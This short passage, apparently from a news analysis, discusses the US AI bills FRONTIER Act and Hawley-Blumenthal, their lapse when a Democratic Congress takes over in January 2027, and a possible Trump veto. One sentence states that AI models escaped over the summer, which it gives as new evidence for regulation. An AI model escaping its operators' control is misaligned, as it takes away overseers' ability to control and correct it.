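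Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will have to reintroduce them. They can change the texts, and they have more evidence than when they wrote the first versions, because models escaped over the summer. But Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and so far he has signed only a voluntary scheme.
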